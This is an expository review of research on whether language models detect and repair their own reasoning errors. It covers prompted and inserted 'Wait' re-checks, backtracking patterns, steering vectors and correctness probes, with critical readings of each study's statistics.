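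Researchers can also study repair by prompting for it. After each first answer, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the model again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Because the experimenters triggered these re-checks, the results show what happens once a model reconsiders, not whether it would have noticed a problem. On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass changed 50,574 answers from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The last two columns below give each model's counts as shares of its initially wrong and initially right answers.

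| Model and task | First pass | Second pass | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |

On maths, the smallest model's second pass corrected more answers than it spoiled. This was a real improvement, since simply resampling would have produced about equal numbers of gains and losses. But the model spoiled right answers at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones, and accuracy rose because it had started with twice as many wrong answers. A model that could recognise its right answers should have spoiled far fewer. The 7-billion-parameter model was better at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones, while Llama did so badly that reconsidering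 lowered its score.

Larger models also struggle with repair when the task has no single right answer. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question needs a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and must not copy a published item. Other models judged the questions, and a model whose question was rejected had to explain why it had failed and try again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%, and models marketed for their reasoning ability improved no more than the others. In 97 of 120 categorised failures, the new attempt had the same kind of fault as the old one. Some repeats would happen by chance, especially if one fault was very common. But the models had already been told that the question was bad,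 so their difficulty was in using that information.

### Early repairs and late bursts

In long traces, the timing of revisions is more informative than their presence. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B generated, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They used the same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, to score how strongly each line backtracked.

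On the 2024 problems, with a cut-off in the middle of the scale, 77–80% of correct traces and 98–99% of wrong ones contained at least one backtrack. The first backtrack typically came after about 2,500 words in correct traces and about 3,500 in wrong ones. Backtracking also continued to the end of wrong traces, making up nearly 10% of lines in the last twentieth, compared with under 2% in correct traces. The researchers grouped backtracks that started within 500 words of each other into bursts. The average wrong trace had about four bursts of two or more backtracks, compared with 1.2 in the average correct trace.

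These timings help explain why d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found so few shifts. Their judge read only the first 4,096 characters, or roughly 700 words, and most backtracks of this strength in Qwen3-8B's traces came much later.

Wrong traces were also longer, with a median of 14,898 words against 5,752 for correct ones on the 2024 problems. Comparing traces at the same relative position accounts for length but not difficulty, because the main results pool all the problems from one year. The pattern also appeared in 11 other model and test set pairings, although the difference was small for Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 0.66 bursts against 0.89.

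Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi read early, isolated backtracks as healthy repair and late bursts of backtracking as a sign of unstable reasoning. This distinction predicts failure fairly well, but it is an ambiguous measure of error detection, because a model that detects that its answer doesn't fit but can't find the reason would also backtrack repeatedly near the end.

One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty, because a burst of backtracking in a failed trace tracked a real error. The problem asks for the smallest number whose fourth power plus one is divisible by 17². Qwen3-8B made a slip in expanding $(2 + 17t)^4 + 1$, writing −16 instead of −17, and got an equation with no solution. It then wrote that this contradicted Hensel's lemma, which guarantees a solution here, and correctly concluded that the mistake must be in the expansion. The labels count this one discovery as a burst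 of four backtracks, and the trace as wrong because the model finally answered 134 instead of 110. But 134⁴ + 1 is also divisible by 17², so the model had apparently repaired the slip and then missed a smaller solution.

### Checks that do not affect the answer

A check can come at the right moment and still have no influence on what follows. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) devised a True-Thinking Score to measure how much each step affects a model's answer. They cut off the trace after the step, append "The final result is", and measure the probability that the model gives to $y^*$, the answer it reached after the full trace. They repeat this with small random changes to the numbers in the step, in everything before it, or in both.

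Let $s$ be the step, $C$ the text before it, and $s'$ and $C'$ the altered versions. The score has two parts:

$$N = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')$$

$$S = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')$$

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right)$$

$N$ measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier text is intact, and $S$ measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier text is unreliable. Because the score uses absolute values, a step that pushes the model away from its final answer counts as much as one that supports it.

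Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 408" and then checks it with "340 + 68 = 408". With both lines intact, it gives 408 a probability of 0.99. Changing the check to "341 + 68 = 409" lowers this to 0.97, so $N$ is 0.02. If the first line is changed to "17 × 24 = 411", the probability of 408 is 0.60 with the original check and 0.05 with the altered one, so $S$ is 0.55 and the score is 0.285. The model barely needs the check when the first line is right, but relies on it when the first line is wrong. If the model had ignored the check and answered 411 either way, $S$ would have been near zero and the score about 0.01.

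Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores "decorative". A later version of their paper includes tests of 2026 models on competition maths problems. Nearly 60% of the steps written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification steps. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct verification step, and the model ignored the step and gave a wrong answer.

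Deleting steps gives similar results. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed high-scoring ones. A smaller Nemotron model that they fine-tuned on shortened traces kept its 88% accuracy on maths while its average response fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a cut of a third, although the paper describes it as 66%.

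A verification step with no effect on the answer is a problem for the view that the written check catches errors. It does not distinguish between the two readings, because they concern what leads a model to revise, whereas the score measures what the step does afterwards. On the content reading, the model may have evaluated the earlier line in its activations and settled on an answer before it wrote the check. On the self-monitoring reading, the model may have registered that its calculation was reliable, and the written check would then be a by-product. The step could also be a habit picked up from training text, with no evaluation behind it, and the trace could read the same in all three cases.

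A step labeled "decorative" because of its low score may still be useful. The method cuts the trace off right after the step and reads the model's answer there. A line such as "Wait, that can't be right" contains no result and would mainly affect the derivation that the model writes next, which the cut removes. Changing numbers is also a poor test of steps that don't depend on them, such as noticing that the problem asks for the smallest solution or deciding to try another method.

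Small changes are also hard to interpret when the model can recompute the result. If it reads "341 + 68 = 409" after a correct calculation and still answers 408, it may have ignored the line, or it may have detected that the line was wrong. Both give a score near zero, so the method can classify a step as decorative because the model caught the error the researchers inserted.

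## What starts a re-check

The words "Wait, let me check" can enter a trace in three ways. A user can ask the model to check its work, much as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did when they forced a second pass. A program can insert "Wait" while the model is writing, or the model can sample the word without being asked.

The cache is the same whether the model sampled "Wait" or a program inserted it, so the model is equally likely to find an error afterward. But the model samples "Wait" only when something in its activations has made the word likely enough to come up, while a program can insert it even when the model was almost certain to write something else. Inserted words can therefore show what a model does once it re-checks, but only unprompted re-checks can show whether it had registered a problem.

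### When a user asks

Before reasoning models appeared, much of the research on self-correction relied on requests. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again in light of the review. Nobody told the models whether their first answers were right. Accuracy fell for every model they tested on grade-school maths problems and common-sense questions:

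| Model | Maths, first answer | Maths, after two reviews | Common sense, first answer | Common sense, after two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4-Turbo's losses amount to two or three questions. The large losses are harder to attribute to chance. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

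In earlier studies that reported gains from the same procedure, a program compared each answer with the known solution and ended the review once the answer was right. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Each question has five options, so a program that replaced every rejected answer with a random untried option would have reached about 88% in two rounds. The program's signal that an answer was wrong could therefore account for nearly all of the gain.

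The request may have caused some of the losses, since asking for a review suggests that something is wrong. Its wording also affected the scores. After one review, Llama-2 scored 43.5% on maths when asked for "any serious problems" and 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain, although the second wording lowered scores more on the common-sense questions. A more recent paper, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), uses a critic prompt meant to remove the hint by telling the model to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong.

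Since then, researchers have found that models sometimes correct errors mid-answer without being asked. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered a detail, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued from the altered text. On the same kind of grade-school problems, R1's accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the smallest model fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Some of the non-reasoning models wrote phrases like "Wait a minute, let me double-check that".

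A correct final answer doesn't prove that a model noticed the altered detail, and Silver and colleagues note that their alterations may have been easy to spot. Still, the 2023 result no longer supports a general claim that language models cannot correct their reasoning without feedback, though their ability to do so remains limited. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites an analysis by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose remaining errors were deeper.

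### When a program inserts the word

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced a method called budget forcing, which controls how long a model reasons. They first fine-tuned an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. To make the new model, s1-32B, reason for longer, a program then does the following:

1. It lets the model reason until the model is about to produce the token that ends its thinking.
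2. It blocks that token and appends "Wait" to the trace.
3. It lets the model continue from the longer text.
4. When the model tries to stop again, the program either repeats the procedure or lets it answer.

To shorten the reasoning, the program does the opposite and inserts the end-of-thinking token itself, optionally followed by "Final Answer:".

In one example, s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop when a program blocked the stop token and appended "Wait". The model continued with "let's re-read the question carefully", went through the word again and found three. It then attributed its first answer to "a quick reading of the word". The model could count the letters correctly, but it would have stopped at the wrong answer without the program's intervention. Its remark about quick reading is a poor guide to what happened, because the program started the re-check.

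Muennighoff and colleagues also tried other words, and no word at all, each time preventing the model from stopping twice:

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops when it wants | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" did best overall, but AIME has only 30 problems, so its lead there is a single problem. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is four questions out of 198. The result with no added text is more informative. When the model was made to continue without a cue, it solved 14 fewer of the 500 MATH problems, so extra length alone did not help. Adding "Wait" up to six times raised the AIME score to 56.7%, two problems above the starting point, before the gains levelled off. Blocking the end of thinking too often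 could send the model into repetitive loops.

Later results are less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that appending "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. On most problems the answer barely changed, and on some the model went back and forth between answers. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a test of a small model trained to reason within 4,000 tokens. Appending "Wait" to its finished reasoning made the model use more tokens but did not restore the usual benefit of longer reasoning.

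In budget forcing, a program inserts "Wait" whether or not the answer is right, so any sensitivity to errors has to come from what the model does next.

The main evidence that reflection begins before reinforcement learning also uses an inserted "Wait". *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, saved at different points in pretraining, on six sets of problems. The checkpoints received reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,". Some of this reasoning contained errors that another model had added, and some came from the checkpoints' own failed attempts. One partly trained checkpoint, shown its wrong answer to a coding question, wrote "I think I got it wrong" and fixed it. The checkpoints corrected at least one error from another source in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and at least one of their own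 errors in 154.

"At least one" is an easy standard to meet, but accuracy also rose with the amount of pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 across tasks, so the ability to repair reasoning does seem to grow during pretraining. The experiment shows little about what starts a repair, because the researchers supplied the "Wait," themselves, and only after reasoning they knew to be wrong. A model could have scored well by treating "Wait," as a sign that the answer above was wrong, and the test included no correct answers that it could have mistakenly changed.

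### What comes before an unprompted "Wait"

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a cause inside the model. They compared a distilled version of R1 that has 8 billion parameters with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made it. GPT-4o marked the sentences in the reasoning model's traces where it backtracked. The researchers ran both models on these traces and computed a steering vector from each:

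$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean activation near backtracking} - \text{mean activation overall}$$

Adding this vector to the reasoning model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The vector from the base model worked about as well as the one from the reasoning model, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represented something that fine-tuning later connected to backtracking.

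The most effective vectors came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. When the researchers projected the base model's vector onto the model's vocabulary, it did not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but". The vector seems to represent something more abstract, which later layers of the reasoning model convert into backtracking.

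However, the same direction is a poor detector of backtracking. It was active across much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several heuristics that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model and do not know what the direction represents. It could represent doubt about the current approach, or it could mark that the model has just proposed an answer or finished a thought, which is a natural place to check even if nothing is wrong.

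Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, while its text stayed coherent. The noise might have disrupted the model's processing, and the model might have detected the disruption, which would be self-monitoring. But the noise could also have caused mistakes in the text that the model then caught by reading it, or it could have weakened whatever normally suppresses "Wait". The researchers did not determine which explanation is correct, although comparing the text before each extra "Wait" would help distinguish these explanations.

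Some features do hold "wait" back. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the same two models with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations of both into one list of features. For each of 32,768 features they estimated how much it contributed to the probability of "wait" just before the word appeared:

$$m_j = P(\text{wait}) - P(\text{wait} \mid f_j = 0)$$

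Here $f_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, and setting it to zero switches the feature off. The 50 features that raised the probability most were mainly active around backtracking. The 50 that lowered it most had more varied roles, such as restarting from the beginning, expressing uncertainty or concluding. Whether the model writes "wait" therefore depends on the balance between features that make it more likely and features that make other continuations more likely.

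Troitskii and colleagues then strengthened individual features while the model looked for three primes that add up to 100. One feature made it return to its initial approach, and another made it write "I don't know" over and over. The model's original reasoning on this problem had been correct, so the words of doubt came from the added vector, not from a mistake. On 100 harder maths problems, strengthening a feature that promotes "wait" made responses longer by a median of 45% and cut accuracy from 81% to 61%. But the researchers examined only positions just before "wait", so they did not establish whether any of these features respond to errors.

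Instructions about length also affect how often a model re-checks. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared activations after requests for detailed and for concise reasoning, and found a direction in the earlier and middle layers that encodes how much thinking to do. Adding "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to a prompt moved the activations opposite ways along it. Later layers then favoured either words like "but" and "however" or words like "so" and "therefore", and the final layers made "Wait" more or less likely. They call this process "human-like" and its first stage "latent monitoring". The experiment doesn't support that label, because the user's request about length moved the activations along this direction. A setting for how thoroughly to work can influence how often a model re-checks without indicating whether the current step is wrong.

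Uncertainty seems to play a modest part in starting re-checks. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of reasoning steps in the 8-billion-parameter distilled model on grade-school maths problems. Steps just before a re-check had higher entropy than other steps, with peak values about half a standard deviation higher. If peak values are roughly normally distributed, a random step from before a re-check would have a higher peak than a random other step about 64% of the time. Problem difficulty may explain some of this difference. Yan and colleagues also found that a "reflection direction" helped predict whether the final answer was right, but they measured it at the end of the reasoning, so it can't show what started any particular re-check. When they steered a 14-billion-parameter model against this direction, it used 43% fewer tokens on the same kind of problem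 and lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so most of the re-checks it skipped were probably unnecessary.

The most direct evidence that errors trigger re-checks comes from Kou and colleagues, who gave OLMo-3 models two versions of the same partial solution, one correct and one with an injected arithmetic error. They counted how often the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. The text contained no instruction to check. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the versions with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones, which gives a $d'$ of 0.77. Afterwards the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%, and $d'$ was 1.29, so the model had become more sensitive to errors and also more likely to write "wait" whether or not there was an error.

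These rates describe a tendency but do not explain each "wait". If one step in twenty were wrong and the final rates held, only about 13% of the "waits" would follow an error. The test also covered only arithmetic errors that the researchers had inserted.

### A strong and a weak condition

One proposed requirement for self-monitoring is that the system itself must start the re-check, not a user, a program or an inserted word. Call this the self-initiation condition. In its strong form, no outside prompt may lead to the re-check. In its weak form, the trigger must depend on a state of the system that carries information about the present error. Despite these names, a re-check can meet either condition without meeting the other:

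| Case | Strong: no outside prompt | Weak: trigger depends on a state that carries information about the error |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher tells every student to check her work | No | No |
| An outside timer orders a check every ten steps | No | No |
| A timer inside the system does the same | Yes | No |
| A bookkeeper has learned to add every column twice | Yes | No |
| A bookkeeper has learned to stop when a total looks wrong | Yes | Yes |

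The teacher's instruction explains why the student checks, but perhaps not which line she checks first. If she goes straight to a division she felt unsure of, her choice of line meets the weak condition even though the start of her check does not. This is a good objection to making self-initiation part of the definition of self-monitoring, since a person can monitor herself during a check that someone else ordered. Self-initiation works better as a rule about evidence, because when someone else starts a check, the fact that it happened doesn't show whether the student had noticed a problem.

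The timers show that the strong condition is too easy to meet. Moving the timer from outside the system to inside changes whether the system meets it, although the checks happen at the same steps for the same reason. If errors are equally likely at every step, checking every tenth step covers 10% of the wrong steps and 10% of the right ones, so $d'$ is zero. Such a system may still find errors in the steps it checks, but it doesn't choose those steps based on where errors are likely.

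The strong condition can also be too strict. In their crossword prompt, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked for a "Wait" after every failed check. The rule and even the words came from outside the model, so a re-check under this rule fails the strong condition. But if the model followed the rule accurately, each "Wait" depended on its finding that something didn't fit, which makes it more informative about the model than a sampled "Wait" that would have appeared at that point anyway.

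The weak condition is therefore the better guide to whether a system noticed something, but it must also require that the information be in the system's own state. In the earlier self-correction studies, the decision to try again depended on whether the answer was wrong, but only the program, not the model, contained that information.

### Whether a trained habit counts

A reasoning model's "Wait" usually meets the strong condition, since nobody asks for it at the time. But the model may have learned to re-check from its training data or reward, so one could argue that the trainers started the re-check in advance.

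Researchers can easily install and remove the habit, which supports this view. Kou and colleagues needed only 512 correct solutions with sentences that began with "Wait" to make their small model write the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. The model's accuracy rose as reinforcement learning removed the habit, so it evidently did not need the habit to reason better. Style can also switch such a habit on or off. When Silver and colleagues had the reasoning model QwQ continue an altered solution that another model had begun, it often failed to start its usual self-evaluation, apparently because the opening was in an unfamiliar style. Its accuracy was 24.0%, compared with 66.4% when it continued its own altered opening.

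However, people also learn to check their work, often from teachers who make them do it. The teacher doesn't start every later check, because where a disposition came from and what triggers it are separate questions. In the OLMo-3 test, the same model received both versions of each solution, and "wait" followed the version with the error much more often. The model's training was the same in both cases, so the error, not training alone, explains the difference.

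A critic could reply that a person who learned to check also understands why checking matters and can decide when to skip it. That may well matter to whether she reasons critically, but it is a stricter standard than self-initiation, and much human checking would fail it too. For example, a cashier who recounts the change when the pile looks too small may do it without deciding to.

The case for counting trained habits is stronger, provided they meet the weak condition. OLMo-3's "Wait" meets it for injected arithmetic errors. The habit that Kou and colleagues trained with 512 solutions has no such support, because those solutions were correct and gave the model no errors to associate with the word. Researchers would have to test each model separately, and ideally each kind of error.

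A system can meet the weak condition without monitoring itself. A SAT solver meets it whenever a conflict makes it backtrack. People tend to write "wait" after mistakes, so a model that learns to predict their text can learn to write "wait" after a false equation, whoever wrote the equation. The state that triggers the word then carries information about the error, as the weak condition requires, but the content reading fully explains it.

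Training on R1's text might teach a distilled model to write "Wait" when it is itself uncertain, even though nobody designed that trigger and the text never mentions it. If R1 wrote "Wait" because of some internal sign that its calculation was unreliable, the smaller model never had access to that sign. But it had its own activations while learning to predict R1's traces. If the same steps were difficult for both models, the smaller model's uncertainty would have helped it predict where "Wait" came next, and training could have connected the two.

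## Error signals inside the model that the text does not show

A distilled model could connect its own uncertainty to the word "Wait" only if its activations carried information about that uncertainty. Researchers have looked in the activations for error signals of this kind, including ones that leave no mark on the trace. They often describe their findings as "awareness" or "knowing", which runs three different claims together:

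- **Present:** the activations carry information about an error.
- **Used:** the information affects what the model writes, so changing it would change the text.
- **Self-directed:** the model represents the information as being about its own processing.

When a model writes a false equation such as "17 × 24 = 398", a pattern in its activations might mark the equation as false without affecting anything the model does. If the pattern made "Wait" more likely, the model would be using it, but the pattern could still be an assessment of the equation and not of the model's own calculation. An error signal that the model uses is therefore compatible with the content reading, while the self-monitoring reading also requires the signal to be about the model's own calculation.

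### How a correctness probe works

A correctness probe predicts from a model's activations whether a trace ends in the right answer. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built theirs in four steps:

1. They had a model solve 100 maths problems and labelled each trace 1 if its final answer was wrong and 0 if it was right.
2. They ran the model over each finished trace and recorded the activations at the last token, which gave one vector $\mathbf{h}$ per layer.
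3. For each layer, they fitted a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that the formula below came as close as possible to the labels.
4. They kept the layer whose probe did best on traces left out of the fitting, and tested it on 200 new problems.

$$p(\text{wrong} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A vector from Qwen2.5-3B, the 3-billion-parameter model they studied most closely, has 2,048 entries, so the probe has 2,048 weights. With that many weights and only 100 traces, a probe can fit its training data perfectly without learning anything general, so it must be tested on new problems.

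The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong traces score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A $d'$ of 1.29, which OLMo-3 reached with its "waits", corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82 if both groups of scores follow normal curves of equal width.

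On the 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.95. Sampling five answers and measuring their agreement reached 0.82, and asking the model to rate its confidence reached only 0.67. Its average rating was 4.87 out of 5 when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong.

Results for the other eight models varied. On new problems, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 reached 0.85, while Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.92 in cross-validation to 0.72. The highest cross-validation figure, 0.98, came from a 72-billion-parameter model that solved only 33% of the problems, although the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family solved 53%. The larger model's lower score is odd, and some of its answers may have been cut short or misread, which a probe could easily predict.

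### Forecasting failure is different from detecting an error

Yuan and colleagues also trained a probe on activations from the first reasoning step alone. It reached 0.79, while a classifier trained on the words of that step reached 0.59. They call the difference a "concealment gap" and conclude that the model registers errors that its text does not show.

By their own account, no error has yet appeared in the text at that point, so the probe must be predicting failure rather than detecting a mistake. The simplest basis for that prediction is the difficulty of the problem. The comparison with the text classifier also gives the probe an advantage. The classifier used weighted word counts from the first step alone and could not check a calculation, whereas the activations also carry information from the question. The sample was small, with 89 traces and a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to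 0.84. On those traces, even the last token of the full trace gave an AUROC of only 0.80, well short of 0.95.

A probe for errors can reach a very high AUROC by detecting only how hard the problem is, with no information about how the particular attempt went. Suppose a model makes half of its attempts on easy problems, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and half on hard ones, where it succeeds 10% of the time. The probe gives every attempt at a hard problem the same score and every attempt at an easy problem a lower one. Since 90% of the wrong attempts are on hard problems and 90% of the right ones are on easy problems, the probe ranks 81% of wrong-right pairs correctly, ties on 18% and gets 1% backwards. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.90.

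Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of wrong-right pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A probe that detects only difficulty scores exactly 0.5 within problems. But when a study uses one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, so the pooled figure depends entirely on comparisons between problems.

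The effect is large in real data. Bulut predicted the outcome of each of 192,000 R1 traces from how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This scored 0.87 without using the trace itself. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that reads activations after four tokens. It scored 0.85 across problems but 0.50 among attempts at the same problem.

Yuan and colleagues did run a within-problem check. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and, where a problem had both right and wrong traces, compared the probe's error scores for the two groups. The last column below gives a rough AUROC calculated from the size of the difference ($d$, in standard deviations), again assuming normal curves of equal width.

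| Model | Problems with mixed results | $d$ | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| R1-distilled 7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe still separates right from wrong traces, but far less well than 0.95 suggests. For the distilled version of R1, the right traces had slightly higher error scores than the wrong ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). Yuan and colleagues attribute this result to the small number of mixed problems. They may be right, but they still have no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond difficulty in the only reasoning model they tested.

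*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence that activations carry some information about the individual attempt. It studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. After adjustment for question difficulty, activations early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions, but they still separated right and wrong answers to the same question.

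For reasoning models, much of the signal is also visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, 2026) tested Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. Their probe reached 0.81 for both sizes. A classifier that used eleven simple features of the text, such as how often the model verified or backtracked and where the final answer appeared, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's output to these features improved the predictions, so the activations contained information that the features missed, but the advantage was much smaller than the 0.20 that Yuan and colleagues found.

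Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find where traces go wrong. They had the model continue from many points along each wrong trace, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and marked the step after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. None of their individual probes located this step better than a rule that predicts a late step from the length of the trace. In the larger model, the correctness probe's estimate dropped at this step compared with other steps at similar positions. But by the end of the trace, the probe gave 81% of the traces that had failed at one such step at least a 50% chance of being right. A signal this coarse might prompt a model to check its work but would help it little in choosing which step to check.

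### Attempts to put the signal to use

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the signal could improve a model's answers and concluded that it is "diagnostic, not causal". Their four experiments test different things, and none quite establishes that conclusion.

In the first experiment, they removed the probe's error direction from the activations while the model was writing. The largest gain was 4 percentage points, in a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering at the same strength lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 6 points. This is the most relevant of the four experiments, and it suggests the direction has little influence on whether a solution succeeds.

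Next, they had the model make several attempts at each problem and used the probe to choose one. With 12 attempts, Qwen2.5-3B scored 62% this way, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. A perfect selector would have scored 88%. These results are better evidence of what the probe measures than of whether the model uses that information. All 12 attempts are at the same problem, so information about difficulty can't help to choose between them, and a probe that mostly measures difficulty would score about this low.

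They also had models retry their answers. Retrying every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, and retrying only answers known to be wrong raised it by 1. Even a perfect error signal would have helped little here, because the models could rarely fix the errors. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) found a similar gap between detecting and correcting errors in a reasoning model that researchers interrupted with questions. The resulting shift in the model's activations partly revealed whether it was right, but the questions did not consistently move it towards correct answers. Questions that targeted uncertainty tended to make it doubt correct reasoning.

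The last experiment was activation patching, in which Yuan and colleagues blended activations from a correct trace into the model's new attempt at the same problem. With an equal blend, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. But patching replaces much more than an error signal, and the output became incoherent, so the fall is weak evidence about what the error signal does. When they subtracted only the error direction, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. The percentages fit a set of 15 problems, which would mean the model solved only two more, too small a gain to support a conclusion. The result still conflicts with their claim that all four interventions failed.

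All four experiments measured final accuracy. Yuan and colleagues did not count how often the models rechecked their work. A model could use an error signal to start a re-check and then fail to fix anything. Their study therefore supports the claim that models contain some information about errors, but it leaves open whether models use it.

### Injected errors that the probe detects

Natural errors cluster on hard problems, so a probe could detect difficulty rather than error. To avoid this, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, injected errors into 500 generated arithmetic problems, each with two to four stages solved in order. A program replaced the answer to an earlier stage with a wrong one, such as a number that was one too high or ten times too large. The probe had to distinguish the corrupted and clean versions of the same problem, so it could not rely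 on differences in difficulty.

The researchers tested four ordinary models, and tested one of them, Qwen3-4B, again with its reasoning mode switched on. The best probe for each set-up reached an AUROC above 0.98. When they trained a probe on four types of error and tested it on a fifth, its AUROC was always above 0.91, so it had not simply learned to recognise one kind of wrong number.

Goel and colleagues then used the same probes to predict which injected errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. The two results are compatible because nearly every corrupted version triggered the probe, whether or not the final answer became wrong.

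However, the prediction result rests on few cases, because an injected error can spoil a right answer only on problems the model would otherwise have solved, and the four ordinary models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems. The reasoning set-up may also have been faulty. Switching on reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 29.1% to 12.8% on clean problems and from 27.9% to 1.2% on corrupted ones, and extended reasoning should not make a model this much worse at arithmetic.

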